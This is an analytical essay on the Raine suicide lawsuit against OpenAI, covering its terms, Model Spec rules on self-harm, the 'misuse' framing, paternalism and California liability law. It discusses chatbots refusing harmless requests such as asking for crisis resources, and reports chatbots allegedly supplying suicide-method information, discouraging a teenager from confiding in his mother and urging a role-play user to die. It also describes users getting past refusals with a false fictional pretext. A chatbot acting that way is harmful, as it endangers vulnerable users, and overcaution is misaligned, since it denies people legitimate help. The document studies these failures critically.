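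OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) took effect on 11 December 2024, so they covered the months in which Raine asked about suicide. Users had to be at least 13, and anyone under 18 needed permission from a parent or guardian. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, teenagers must also ask that adult to read the terms with them. The 2024 terms did not allow users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI told users not to treat the chatbot's output as a substitute for professional advice, and stated in capital letters that users relied on it at their sole risk.

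The terms also made users responsible for "Content", which OpenAI defined as what the user types and what ChatGPT writes back. OpenAI probably had copyright and similar problems in mind. Read literally, though, the clause is broader than the user-provocation defence, because it makes users responsible even for harmful replies they did nothing to provoke.

The rule on self-harm was in OpenAI's usage policies. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) reports that the company reorganised these policies in January 2024 into lists that included "universal" prohibitions. In a copy on the website WiredWhite, the rule is not to use the service "to harm yourself or others", and promoting suicide or self-harm is given as an example. OpenAI shortened this in its court filing to a ban on using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's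 misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

The short version could cover any conversation about suicide. The original is narrower because it covers only using the chatbot to harm oneself, which arguably includes asking it for help with a suicide plan but doesn't include confiding a wish to die.

### From refusal to conversation

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI weakened the model's instructions twice. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm from July 2022 until 8 May 2024, when OpenAI replaced that rule five days before launching GPT-4o. OpenAI then allegedly loosened the new rule on 12 February 2025. The documents support only part of this account.

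The 2022 guidelines, which the lawyers reproduce, list several kinds of "inappropriate content" that the model should refuse with a reply such as "I can't answer that". The entry on self-harm covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it. OpenAI therefore did require flat refusals of requests for such content, but the reproduced passage doesn't cover a user who writes that they feel suicidal without requesting any. The old rule was stricter than the later ones in one respect. It covered depictions, so a model that followed it would also have refused requests presented as fiction.

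OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which replaced it, was the first public draft of the company's description of how its models should behave. Its rules, which users can't override, banned the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI put its guidance on mental health among the defaults, which have less authority. That guidance told the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". For example, OpenAI marked as wrong a reply in which the chatbot says it is uncomfortable and suggests another topic.

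The family is therefore right that OpenAI told the model to keep talking. But the document puts the ban on enabling self-harm above engagement, while the family's lawyers allege that engagement became the "primary directive" and the ban came second.

The claim about February 2025 is weaker. The family alleges that OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" and only asked the model to take extra care. *One pager on amended complaint*, a summary of the family's case, describes this as downgrading the ban. The list in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does omit self-harm, but the May 2024 rules had no "disallowed content" category, and the new version gave self-harm its own section. The model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and OpenAI gave this rule the highest level of authority. The complaint quotes the ban a few paragraphs after making the allegation.

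OpenAI did change the guidance on tone. The February version has much more about acknowledging feelings and avoiding judgement, and the instruction that the model "should not" quit the conversation became "should never". The sample reply to a user asking for suicide methods still refuses the request, but ends by inviting the user to talk. The guidance also warns against normalising harmful behaviour and pretending to know what the person is going through.

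Neither document shows how OpenAI had trained the model that Raine used. In May 2024, the company wrote that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form for training, although parts of the document came from material the company had used. In February 2025, it wrote that its released models did not fully follow the document. The family says that ChatGPT was giving Raine information about methods in January, before the second change.

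Their lawyers present the model's offer to help him with a letter as an example of the model following the February guidance, but a model that followed the ban would not have made it. OpenAI can't rely much on the ban either, because a written rule is not evidence that the safeguard worked.

### The instruction to assume good intentions

OpenAI also told the model to assume good intentions, which could matter when a user gives a false reason for a dangerous question. In May 2024 this was a general default, illustrated with questions about insider trading and a business competitor. In February 2025 OpenAI applied it to requests that might involve illicit behaviour. It said the model should normally comply if the user's purpose was unclear and no other rule forbade an answer, and should never ask about the user's intent to decide whether to refuse.

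The ban on enabling self-harm was one of the rules that could forbid an answer, and neither version told the model to assume that a suicidal user was safe. But to apply the ban, the model has to judge whether an answer would enable self-harm, which often depends on why the person is asking. A model trained to interpret everyone charitably may decide too easily that a question is harmless.

A model trained not to ask about intent may also fail to ask a suicidal person about suicidal intent, as suicide-prevention gatekeepers learn to do. OpenAI restricted only questions meant to decide whether to refuse, so the model could still ask whether someone was safe, though OpenAI's guidance on self-harm didn't include an instruction to do so. OpenAI did tell the model to consider context and the user's history, so a recent disclosure of suicidal thoughts should have outweighed the charitable assumption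 about the user's intent.

### Should a chatbot stay in the conversation?

Many clinicians warn that an abrupt refusal can make a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts feel ashamed or more alone. The person may have tried telling a chatbot before telling a parent or doctor, and "I can't answer that" is a discouraging first response.

Most people who bring up suicide are not describing a plan. They may be grieving, worried about a friend or writing an essay. Even among people with suicidal thoughts, most have not made a plan. In a 2023 government survey, about 5% of American adults reported serious thoughts of suicide, and 1.4% reported making a suicide plan. Ryan McBain, who led a study of chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that conversations in this "gray zone" can start innocently and develop in various directions.

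The same study shows that refusing more often is not necessarily safer. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78% of the time, but was reluctant to answer some low-risk ones, including a request for good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A stricter refusal rule might have stopped some of the dangerous answers, but could also have blocked more of the useful ones.

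The first argument against the change is that chatbots are unreliable over long conversations. A model that continues the discussion instead of ending it with a refusal has to reply safely every time, not just once. OpenAI's instructions contained little about what to do on the fiftieth message, or after someone had turned down a crisis line.

A trained gatekeeper also brings in other people, but OpenAI told the model never to contact anyone on its own initiative. In one example, about a stranger outside the user's home, the chatbot replies that it is calling the police, and OpenAI marked that reply as "overstepping." The restriction is sensible for software that can misread a joke or a novel, but it meant the chatbot could not bring in anyone else when listening to a suicidal user wasn't enough.

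The *First Amended Complaint* cites an open letter of September 2025 in which a group of clinicians recommended that chatbots respond immediately when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. They wanted the chatbot to explain that it is not human and can't provide the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust or a crisis line. OpenAI's examples of bad replies include a very similar one, in which the chatbot says it is not a therapist and gives a helpline number.

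The clinicians' version has the advantage of telling the user truthfully what a chatbot can't do. OpenAI's objection to such replies is also reasonable, since the person may feel dismissed. A chatbot could give the clinicians' message and then keep talking while the person decides whom to call. No trial has shown which approach leads more people to accept help.

### Separating support from assistance

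The table compares what OpenAI told each side in early 2025.

| Subject | Rule for the user | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Be at least 13, with a parent's permission if under 18 | Same guidance on suicidal thoughts for every age |
| Self-harm | Do not use the service to harm yourself | Never encourage or enable it, but keep talking and offer support |
| Safeguards | Do not bypass them | Do not let arguments or role-play change how the rules apply |
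| Relying on replies | Do not treat them as professional advice | Help the user feel heard and suggest other help when appropriate |

Going by OpenAI's short summary of its policy, the rules for users conflict with the rules for the model. Users must not use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, but the model must respond warmly when they bring up the subject. If a 16-year-old sends a suicidal message and the chatbot responds with sympathy and offers to keep talking, he has little reason to think he is breaking a rule.

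The full texts are easier to reconcile if we separate support from assistance. Users may say that they want to die, and the model should listen and help them find other people to turn to. They are not allowed to ask for help harming themselves, and the model must not give it. This reading fits the wording of both documents and matches what therapists do. Shneidman discussed suicide openly with his patient but refused to let her leave with the means to carry out her plan.

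It also limits how far OpenAI can use its rules against a user. On this reading, Raine broke no rule on self-harm by confiding in ChatGPT, although he could still have broken the one on parental permission. He may have broken the self-harm rule by asking for information about methods, but he received that harmful information only because ChatGPT failed to follow an instruction OpenAI had written for that situation.

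In the first Model Spec, OpenAI discussed information that has ordinary uses but could in theory be misused, such as advice to shopkeepers about shoplifting. It called such misuse "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and left it to the usage policies (SiliconANGLE, 2024). But OpenAI gave the model a rule against enabling self-harm. By the company's own distinction, a reply that breaks this rule is misbehaviour by the model, even if the user has also broken a rule.

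Two other passages from February 2025 are awkward for the defence. OpenAI gave self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model could cause by simply doing what a user asked, so it is hard to call such a request "unforeseeable", as its lawyers do. OpenAI also told the model not to let lower-level content, including the model's own earlier messages, influence how it interpreted the rules, so it expected users to try to steer the model and instructed the model to resist.

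The distinction between support and assistance is harder to apply in a real conversation. Agreeing that someone's family would cope without them gives no practical help, but it may encourage them to die. First aid for an injury can save a life, while advice on hiding the injury removes a chance of rescue. A rule that mentions only methods would miss advice on hiding an injury. The ban on "encouraging" self-harm could cover it, but only if the model identified secrecy as a danger.

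### Later rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI revised both sets of rules in October 2025. Its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm, which fits the distinction between support and assistance better than the wording in the court filing. OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it had also changed the Model Spec to make some existing goals more explicit, including that the model should support users' real-world relationships. A model that followed this would not have suggested to Raine that it knew him better than his brother did.

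OpenAI moved partly back toward refusal for teenagers. Altman wrote in September 2025 that the company would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with users under 18, even in creative writing. That December, OpenAI added principles for teenage users to the Model Spec, which put safety ahead of other goals and bar the model from helping teenagers hide dangerous behaviour from the adults who care for them. The two statements are consistent only if the ban on discussing suicide still allows a supportive reply, which a teenager who discloses suicidal thoughts needs.

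OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, keep the October 2025 wording on self-harm and prohibit exposing minors to graphic self-harm content. They also still ban circumventing safeguards, with no exception for a user in distress. Yet according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company may revoke the access of someone who seems to be planning violence, but aims to calm a person at risk of self-harm and guide them to support. That aim is hard to reconcile with treating the person at risk mainly as a rule-breaker.

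Anthropic, which makes Claude, also prohibits users from facilitating, promoting or glamorising suicide and self-harm. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing how Claude should behave, which told the model to give basic safety information or refer people to emergency services whenever a life is at risk. Companies that build products on Claude can't switch this off. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

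In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations. It made a choice similar to OpenAI's by telling them not to use this ability if the user might be at imminent risk of self-harm.

In its shorter published guidelines for the Gemini app, Google says that Gemini should not produce instructions for suicide or self-harm. A separate policy prohibits users from generating content that facilitates self-harm. The restrictions on the user and the model are much the same, but Google says less in these documents about how to treat a person who discloses suicidal thoughts.

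The amount of written guidance poorly predicts what a chatbot will do. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through far more refusals than Claude Opus 5.5 did, even though Anthropic had written much more about other sources of support.

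## Whether a distressed user's steering is misuse

OpenAI's lawyers say that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, partly because he broke the company's rules. People who write about the risks of AI usually use "misuse" more narrowly, to mean deliberately using a capable system to harm other people, as when a fraudster clones a stranger's voice. A suicidal user doesn't fit this definition well, because the person asking for the harmful reply is also the one it could harm.

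### Misuse in research on AI risk

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes how AI risks were already commonly divided into misuse and accidents. In misuse, people use AI unethically, most clearly when they have malicious motives. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended. The paper adds structural risk, in which a technology changes people's circumstances or incentives so that harm becomes more likely, even if nobody misuses it and it works as designed.

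They object that talk of misuse and accidents tends to focus on "the last step in a causal chain". Their example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car, which commentators first blamed on the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but that engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. If a company calls a suicidal user's conversation misuse, people may likewise overlook the company's earlier decisions, such as how heavily to weight user approval in training.

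In the latest *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society. They define misuse as cases where people "deliberately use AI systems to cause harm", and their chapter on it covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. They discuss suicides linked to chatbots under systemic risks to human autonomy, and describe them as isolated cases reported in the media. This suggests that they did not see suicidal users as malicious, although they allow that a risk can belong to more than one category.

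Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort risks by who, if anyone, has bad intentions, because that affects which precautions work. They are concerned with harm to humanity as a whole, so a single death is outside their scope, but their reasoning still applies. In misuse, "the user is an adversary", and the developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from them. One possible precaution is to restrict users who often trigger safety monitors. Developers address mistakes, which involve no adversary, through ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release.

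Someone in a long suicidal crisis will trigger a self-harm monitor more often than almost anyone else. A company that treated those flags as signs of an adversary would restrict the people who most need help.

Somebody may still be at fault for a harmful reply even if it isn't the result of misuse. In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replies that people do assign blame when they call a product failure an accident, citing the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

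### Four accounts of misuse

Futurism reports that OpenAI's filing lists both "unauthorized use" and "unforeseeable use", but these are different. A child's use of a parent's account may be unauthorised, yet any company could foresee it. "Misuse" could mean either of these, or at least two other things.

The simplest account is that misuse means breaking the provider's rules. This account has the advantage that rules are public, apply to everyone and don't require anyone to guess what a user was thinking. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people also needs to tell them what its product is not for. But the company writes the rules, so if it banned any mention of sadness, a user who mentioned feeling sad would be misusing the product under this definition.

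It is also odd to hold a ban on self-harm against the person it protects. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, argued in *Harm to Self* (1986) that one would expect laws meant purely to protect people from themselves to carry gentle penalties. He pointed out that parents do not imprison their children for their own good. A company that uses a protective rule to blame a user for their own death turns that rule into a penalty.

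Most writers on AI risk look at intention instead. Intention separates an attacker from someone careless or confused, and it explains why companies take special precautions against people who will keep trying to get around them. But it is hard to decide what counts as harm. Feinberg distinguishes damaging a person's interests from wronging that person, and cites an old legal maxim that nobody is wronged by what they consent to. If misuse requires an intention to wrong someone, a person who freely chooses to die isn't misusing the chatbot. If an intention to cause damage is enough, they may be misusing it, although many suicidal people mainly want their pain to end.

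A company might instead say that misuse is any use it could not have foreseen. The argument is that the maker can test the product, see how people use it and change it, while each user sees only their own conversations. A chair manufacturer, for example, can foresee that people will stand on its chairs, so if one collapses under someone standing on it, the manufacturer can't simply say that the chair was meant for sitting.

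Foreseeability is a poor definition of misuse, however, because companies also foresee fraud and cyberattacks, which are plainly misuse. It is more useful for deciding when a user's misuse excuses the maker. Vulnerable users are certainly foreseeable now. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 490,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. They also cite research suggesting that people with existing vulnerabilities use AI more heavily. OpenAI published that estimate only after Raine's death, but it had already anticipated requests like his in its instructions to the model.

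### Voluntary choice

The remaining account, which has the strongest philosophical support, is that a use is the user's own responsibility if the user is competent and chose it voluntarily. John Stuart Mill held that society may not compel an adult to do something merely "because it will be better for him to do so", in a passage Dworkin quotes in *Paternalism*. Mill's principle treats adults as entitled to run their own lives, even badly, and helps explain why few people blame a ski shop when an experienced skier breaks a leg.

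Feinberg accepted much of this but asked whether a choice was really the person's own. His position, which he called soft paternalism, permits others to stop people from harming themselves only when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also permits overriding a fully voluntary choice.

In one of his examples, B is drunk and badly informed, and agrees to something dangerous that A proposes. Soft paternalism permits others to stop A until they can find out what B really wants. If B agrees again the next morning, sober and fully informed, they have no further reason to interfere. A chatbot that helps with a suicide plan in the middle of the night is acting on the first kind of agreement without waiting for the second. If it has also been telling the user that nobody would miss them, it has in effect helped to impair the user's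 judgment, as A would have done by getting B drunk.

In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson lists what makes a choice less voluntary on Feinberg's view: coercion, a mistake about an important fact, bad reasoning, being too upset to think clearly, or not having considered the choice carefully. The more grave and irreversible the consequences of a choice, the more voluntary it must be, so a choice to die has to meet the highest standard. A suicidal crisis may involve several of these problems at once, including a mistaken certainty that the pain will never end.

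Voluntariness also matters to causation. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that legal judgments about causes "appeal to a notion which is part of everyday life" (quoted in Lipton, *Causation Outside Law*). We call a dropped match the cause of a fire, for example, but not the oxygen the fire also needs. Hart and Honoré thought that another person's later act breaks the chain of causes only if it is "free, voluntary and informed", according to Oxford Royale's teaching article *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law*. If you push me into someone else, my fall doesn't break the chain between your push and their injury.

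A user's lie to a chatbot comes before the harmful reply, so it can't break the causal chain from the reply to the death. Only something the user does after the reply could break it. The user-provocation defence relies on the steering, but under Hart and Honoré's rule the steering matters mainly as evidence of whether the user's later act was free and informed.

### Five invented cases

Suppose that five people write to chatbots whose rules forbid using them for self-harm or getting around their safeguards.

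A 40-year-old man who intends to kill himself asks a chatbot for information, and it refuses. He then falsely says that he is writing a novel, and it answers. A 15-year-old girl asks a similar question, the chatbot offers, unprompted, to help with a story, and she accepts. A man who has lost his job writes that he would be glad not to wake up tomorrow, but asks for nothing.

A 22-year-old woman who has spent months in a romantic role-play with a chatbot tells its character that she is coming to join him, and he urges her to hurry. A terminally ill 70-year-old woman lives where assisted dying is legal, and her doctors have found her able to decide. She asks a chatbot how the application works and how to tell her children.

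| User | Broke a rule? | Intended harm? | Unforeseeable? | Competent, voluntary choice to die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man who lies about a novel | Yes | Yes, to himself | No | Doubtful |
| Girl who accepts a fictional frame | Possibly | Unclear | No | No |
| Man with a passive wish to die | No | No | No | No |
| Woman in a role-play | Probably not | Unclear | No | Doubtful |
| Patient asking about assisted dying | No | Probably not | No | Yes |

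The man with a passive wish to die isn't misusing the chatbot under any of these accounts. He has told it about that wish, which is what a supportive conversation is for. A rule that counted this as misuse would forbid the disclosures that the company's safeguards are meant to detect.

The girl asked for information that the rules forbid, but she didn't find a way around the safeguard herself. Few people would say that a visitor broke in if a guard opened the gate for them. Mill also meant his principle for adults, so even a well-planned request from a 15-year-old would not carry the same weight.

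The woman in the role-play chose a romance, which is an intended use of an app that offers romantic role-play. That doesn't mean she chose everything the story might lead to. Her message is as ambiguous as Setzer's promise to come home, and the chatbot encouraged her without first asking what she meant.

The accounts disagree most sharply about the man who lied. He broke the rules and meant to harm himself, but the company could easily have foreseen his excuse. His lie shows that he could plan and predict how the chatbot would react, but not that he was thinking clearly about his future or would have wanted the same thing a week later. "Prohibited use" would describe what he did more accurately than "misuse", because it identifies a broken rule without assigning blame.

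The dying patient shows why voluntary choice can't define misuse by itself. Her decision is the most carefully considered of the five, so by that definition she would be the clearest misuser, which is absurd. Whether a decision is voluntary helps determine whether it is the person's own, but not whether she misused a product in reaching it. The patient's death may not even count as harm to her. Arneson notes that, on Feinberg's view, staying alive may no longer be in the interest of someone with a painful terminal illness.

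If she asked the chatbot to help her die outside the legal process, she would be breaking the rules, and it should refuse. Unlike her doctors, the chatbot has only her messages to judge from, so it could refuse without suggesting that she was unable to decide for herself.

### Distress and agency

Some people will object that calling suicidal users victims denies that they make their own choices. People in distress make plans, keep secrets and decide whom to trust. *Fatal Freedom*, a Metapsychology review of a book by Thomas Szasz, describes his view that doctors and the state should neither block nor aid a self-chosen death. Arneson thinks Feinberg too quickly dismissed a similar position, that others must respect any uncoerced choice by a competent adult that doesn't wrong anyone else, however rash. Arneson compares this to a country's right to govern itself badly without its neighbours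 sending in troops.

This objection is right that a distressed person can act deliberately, but someone who acts deliberately can also be a victim. A pensioner who chooses to send her savings to a fraudster is still a victim of fraud. Likewise, someone who lied to a chatbot may still have been its victim.

Mill's principle also limits compulsion and does not entitle anyone to assistance. A chatbot that refuses to help with a suicide plan leaves the user as free as before. On Szasz's view, doctors should not help either. The objection is stronger against calling the police or the user's family, because that could lead to the user being held in hospital against their will.

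Soft paternalists could make a different mistake by demanding so much calm deliberation that no suicidal person could meet the standard. Arneson warns that raising the standard too far would make soft paternalism trivial as a defence of self-determination. The dying patient is a useful test, because a standard that even she couldn't meet would amount to a judgment that nobody should choose to die.

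A soft paternalist can't justify an intervention just by saying that the person will be grateful later, because on Feinberg's view the justification depends on how voluntary the choice is now. Seiden found that most people who were stopped from attempting suicide did not later die by suicide. This is a reason to delay an attempt, since the wish to die may pass, but it doesn't prove that none of those people had chosen voluntarily.

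The two sides may disagree less in practice than their principles suggest. Cholbi observes in *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention* that many people who consider themselves anti-paternalists still support interference such as seat belt laws. *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025) says that suicide prevention seems at first sight an even clearer case for intervening, because the person may be impulsive, overwhelmed or depressed. Arneson himself would sometimes permit interference even with a voluntary choice, if a great deal is at stake and the intrusion is slight. Asking someone whether they are safe is a very slight intrusion and doesn't compel them to do anything.

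### Lies told to a chatbot

The other objection is that nobody can build a tool that detects every lie. A bank clerk who accepts an excellent forgery has done nothing wrong. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lawyers make a similar argument, saying that Raine disguised his intentions.

This defence is good in some cases. If a user with no history gives a believable reason and gets a reply that would have been suitable for an honest person, the company has little to answer for. But a company can't use this defence if its chatbot had access to the user's recent statements about wanting to die, just as a clerk couldn't use it after watching the customer make the forgery.

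A safeguard may also exist mainly for the people who will try to get past it. Some casinos let gamblers put themselves on a list of people to turn away. A gambler on the list who gives a false name has lied, but he is also someone the list is meant to protect. If the staff recognise him and let him in, they can't reasonably blame everything that follows on the false name.

A chatbot doesn't have to decide that a user is lying in order to withhold dangerous details. Let p be the chance that a user who gives a harmless reason is really in danger, H the harm to expect from answering such a user, and C the cost of withholding the details from an honest one. Withholding is better when

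p × H > (1 − p) × C

which means that p must be greater than C/(C + H). If H is 10,000 times C, it is better to withhold the details whenever the chance of danger is greater than about one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show that a chatbot can treat a user as probably honest and still decline. For a user who has talked about their own suicidal thoughts, the chance is likely to be far higher.

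Other kinds of help have little expected harm, so the chatbot should usually give them. For example, a novelist might want to know how a character's sister would grieve or what her friends might say to her. Refusing to talk at all could also hurt someone in danger, and the formula leaves out that harm. A sensible chatbot would withhold only the dangerous details, continue the conversation and ask how the person is.

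### Blame, cause and evidence about the model

People who call a death the result of misuse are often blaming the user, saying that the user's conduct caused the death, and implying that nothing was wrong with the chatbot. These three claims need different evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes naming a cause to explain an event from naming one to assign responsibility. In law, the two often go together. John Gardner, in a later article with the same title for the encyclopedia, writes that the law deals with causes mostly to establish responsibility. The two purposes are easier to separate outside a courtroom.

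To decide how much blame the man who lied deserves, we would need to know his state of mind and what he could reasonably have done differently. Whether the reply caused his death depends on what would have happened if the chatbot had refused. He might have died anyway, or he might have phoned a friend.

Even if the man started the chain of events, that doesn't settle the question of cause either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide describes people who are responsible for their own deaths but did not cause them, because they set events in motion that someone else completed. So a court or a family could accept that the man was partly responsible and still ask what the reply contributed.

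To judge the model, by contrast, we need only the text it received and its reply. If a paid tester sent the same messages and got the same answer, the company would record a fault, although the tester had done nothing wrong and nobody had died. The fault is no less serious if the user is desperate or has lied. A model can also fail without anyone dying. If the man who lost his job got a cruel reply, then rang his sister and recovered, the company should still fix the problem. A person may also die after a conversation in which the chatbot did everything well.

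Steering matters when assessing the model because it shows how much pressure the safeguard withstood. A harmful answer to one plain question reveals a worse weakness than the same answer after two hundred carefully disguised questions. This measure of the safeguard's strength is the same whether the person applying the pressure is a criminal, a researcher or a teenager in a crisis.

The label also affects what a company does next. If its staff treat the man's conversation as an attack, they may close his account and leave the model as it is. The next person who gave the same excuse would then probably get the same answer.

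## How courts divide responsibility between user and company

In California, misuse is also a legal defence with its own definition, and courts consider it late in a case. The judge first decides whether product law covers a chatbot, and whether the law protects its output as speech or as someone else's content. Duty and causation come next. A jury compares the user's fault with the company's only if the family's claim survives these questions.

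### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies only to products. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the judge agrees, the families would probably lose their strict liability claims.

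In suits over social media, courts have disagreed about whether a platform is a product or a service. In 2023 one California judge decided that Facebook was more like a service because it connects its users. A federal judge in the same state declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each disputed feature worked like a product. Judge Conway took a similar approach in the Garcia case. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), which advises companies on defending such suits, treats the question as still open after her order. That is fair, because she decided only that the claims could go forward, and her order doesn't bind California judges.

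ChatGPT has features of both a product and a service. OpenAI delivers it over the internet and keeps changing it, as a service provider would. But it also supplies the same software to hundreds of millions of people, and no employee writes the replies. It seems better to consider each feature separately, since a classifier's threshold is a design choice whether the court calls the whole system a product or a service.

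A ruling that chatbots are not products wouldn't end the cases. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims but let an ordinary negligence claim continue.

If ChatGPT is a product, California has two tests for whether its design is defective. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT fails the first because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The other test weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, once a family shows that the design caused the harm, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This could matter a great deal here, because OpenAI holds the training records and test results.

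National Law Review points out that either test is difficult to apply to a language model because nobody programmed a particular reply, so it is hard to say which part of the design should have been different. But a family could point to a feature around the model, such as software that flagged messages about self-harm and then let the conversation continue, without having to explain why the model produced each word. Arnold & Porter expects design claims to depend on evidence that a safer alternative was feasible. The large differences between chatbots given the same script are evidence of that kind, but those chatbots ran on 2026 models, so a family would still have to show what OpenAI could have built in 2024.

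### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people can rarely sue a social network over another user's post. The law doesn't protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content.

A chatbot company could argue that the user supplied the content, since the user's messages make up much of the text from which the model generates its reply. This version of the user-provocation defence looks weak, because the company's model generated the reply. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover text an AI generates, although a remark at a hearing doesn't bind any court. The argument is stronger for a character's description on Character.AI,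 which another user may have written, than for the replies the model generates from it.

The free speech defence has a stronger history. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music sued the singer and his record company. The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal, holding that the First Amendment protected the songs because they were neither aimed at causing a listener's imminent suicide nor likely to cause it.

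The parents suing Osbourne had relied on an earlier case in which a radio station was liable for a fatal crash, after it offered prizes to teenage drivers who raced to find its disc jockey. The court thought Osbourne's position was different because he had recorded the songs years earlier and had not interacted with particular listeners or urged them on in real time. That reasoning helps today's families, because a chatbot does interact with particular users and urge them on in real time.

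A Minnesota case suggests how courts might separate punishable replies from protected ones if they treat chatbot output as speech. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had sought out suicidal strangers online and encouraged them to die. It held that the state could not criminalize advising or encouraging suicide but could criminalize assisting it, even with words alone. By that reasoning, a reply that gave practical information would be easier to punish than one that agreed life was hopeless. However, this was a criminal case about a human speaker, and a judge might be more open to a civil claim about a product's design.

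### Whether the company owed the user care

For a negligence claim, the family must also show that the company owed the user a duty of care. The most difficult California precedent for them is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, who was 24, died by suicide in 1979 after counselling from pastors at his church. His parents said the pastors knew he was suicidal and should have referred him to a psychiatrist or other professional.

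The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no such duty. Being able to foresee a suicide did not by itself create a duty to prevent it. Earlier California decisions had imposed that duty on hospitals, which were caring for the patients and had some control over them. The court also feared that liability would discourage people from giving informal counselling, which many people in distress rely on.

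OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to those pastors because it is not a therapist and has no custody of the user, and because fear of liability might lead companies to make their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide at all. The comparison is strongest against the complaint that ChatGPT should have ended a conversation or called someone. It is weaker against the allegations that ChatGPT gave Raine information about methods and advised him against confiding in his mother, because those replies allegedly added to the danger. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the same court explained that people generally owe reasonable care when their own conduct creates a risk, while a duty to protect someone from other dangers usually requires a special relationship.

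Some families also argue that OpenAI took on a duty by setting up safety teams and promising to look after users' wellbeing. Arnold & Porter replies that courts have not accepted that general statements about safety create a broad duty. A specific promise to one person would be stronger evidence. Joshua Enneking's lawyers allege that ChatGPT told him that describing his plans in detail would bring help. He could have relied on that statement in a way that few people rely on a company's blog posts.

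### When a suicide breaks the causal chain

Courts long treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later event so independent of the defendant's conduct that it ends the defendant's responsibility. Under this rule, even a careless defendant could win without a trial. The law firm Dechert (2024) traces the rule in Washington State to a decision almost a century old.

The rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation always had exceptions. A hospital could be liable for the suicide of a patient it was supposed to protect. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the California Court of Appeal added two more. Suicide did not break the chain if the defendant's negligence had caused a mental condition that led to an uncontrollable impulse to die. If the defendant had meant to cause serious distress, the family needed to show only that the distress was a substantial factor in the death.

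The exception for uncontrollable impulses creates a problem for both sides. OpenAI can cite the false reason Raine gave for a question as evidence that he was planning and in control of himself. His family can answer that a person may plan carefully and still be unable to resist a suicidal impulse, particularly at 16. The test requires a yes-or-no answer, but in the studies of repeated ratings, suicidal impulses rose and fell within hours.

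Several suits try to avoid the problem by relying on criminal law. California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Four of the first eight coordinated suits use negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Tech Justice Law (2026) also alleges deliberate aid and encouragement in its October suits. A suicide would be an odd reason to excuse someone who broke a law meant to prevent suicides. The families still have to prove that somebody acted deliberately, which is difficult if no employee saw the conversation.

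The most important recent challenge to the old rule came from suits over a dangerous product that Amazon sold to people who used it to end their lives. In 2024 the Washington Court of Appeals ruled for Amazon, partly because the buyers had intentionally misused the product. Dechert quotes the court's view that the law imposes "no general duty to protect others from self-inflicted harm". The families appealed, and the Washington Supreme Court reversed the ruling in *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc*, in an opinion by Justice Whitener.

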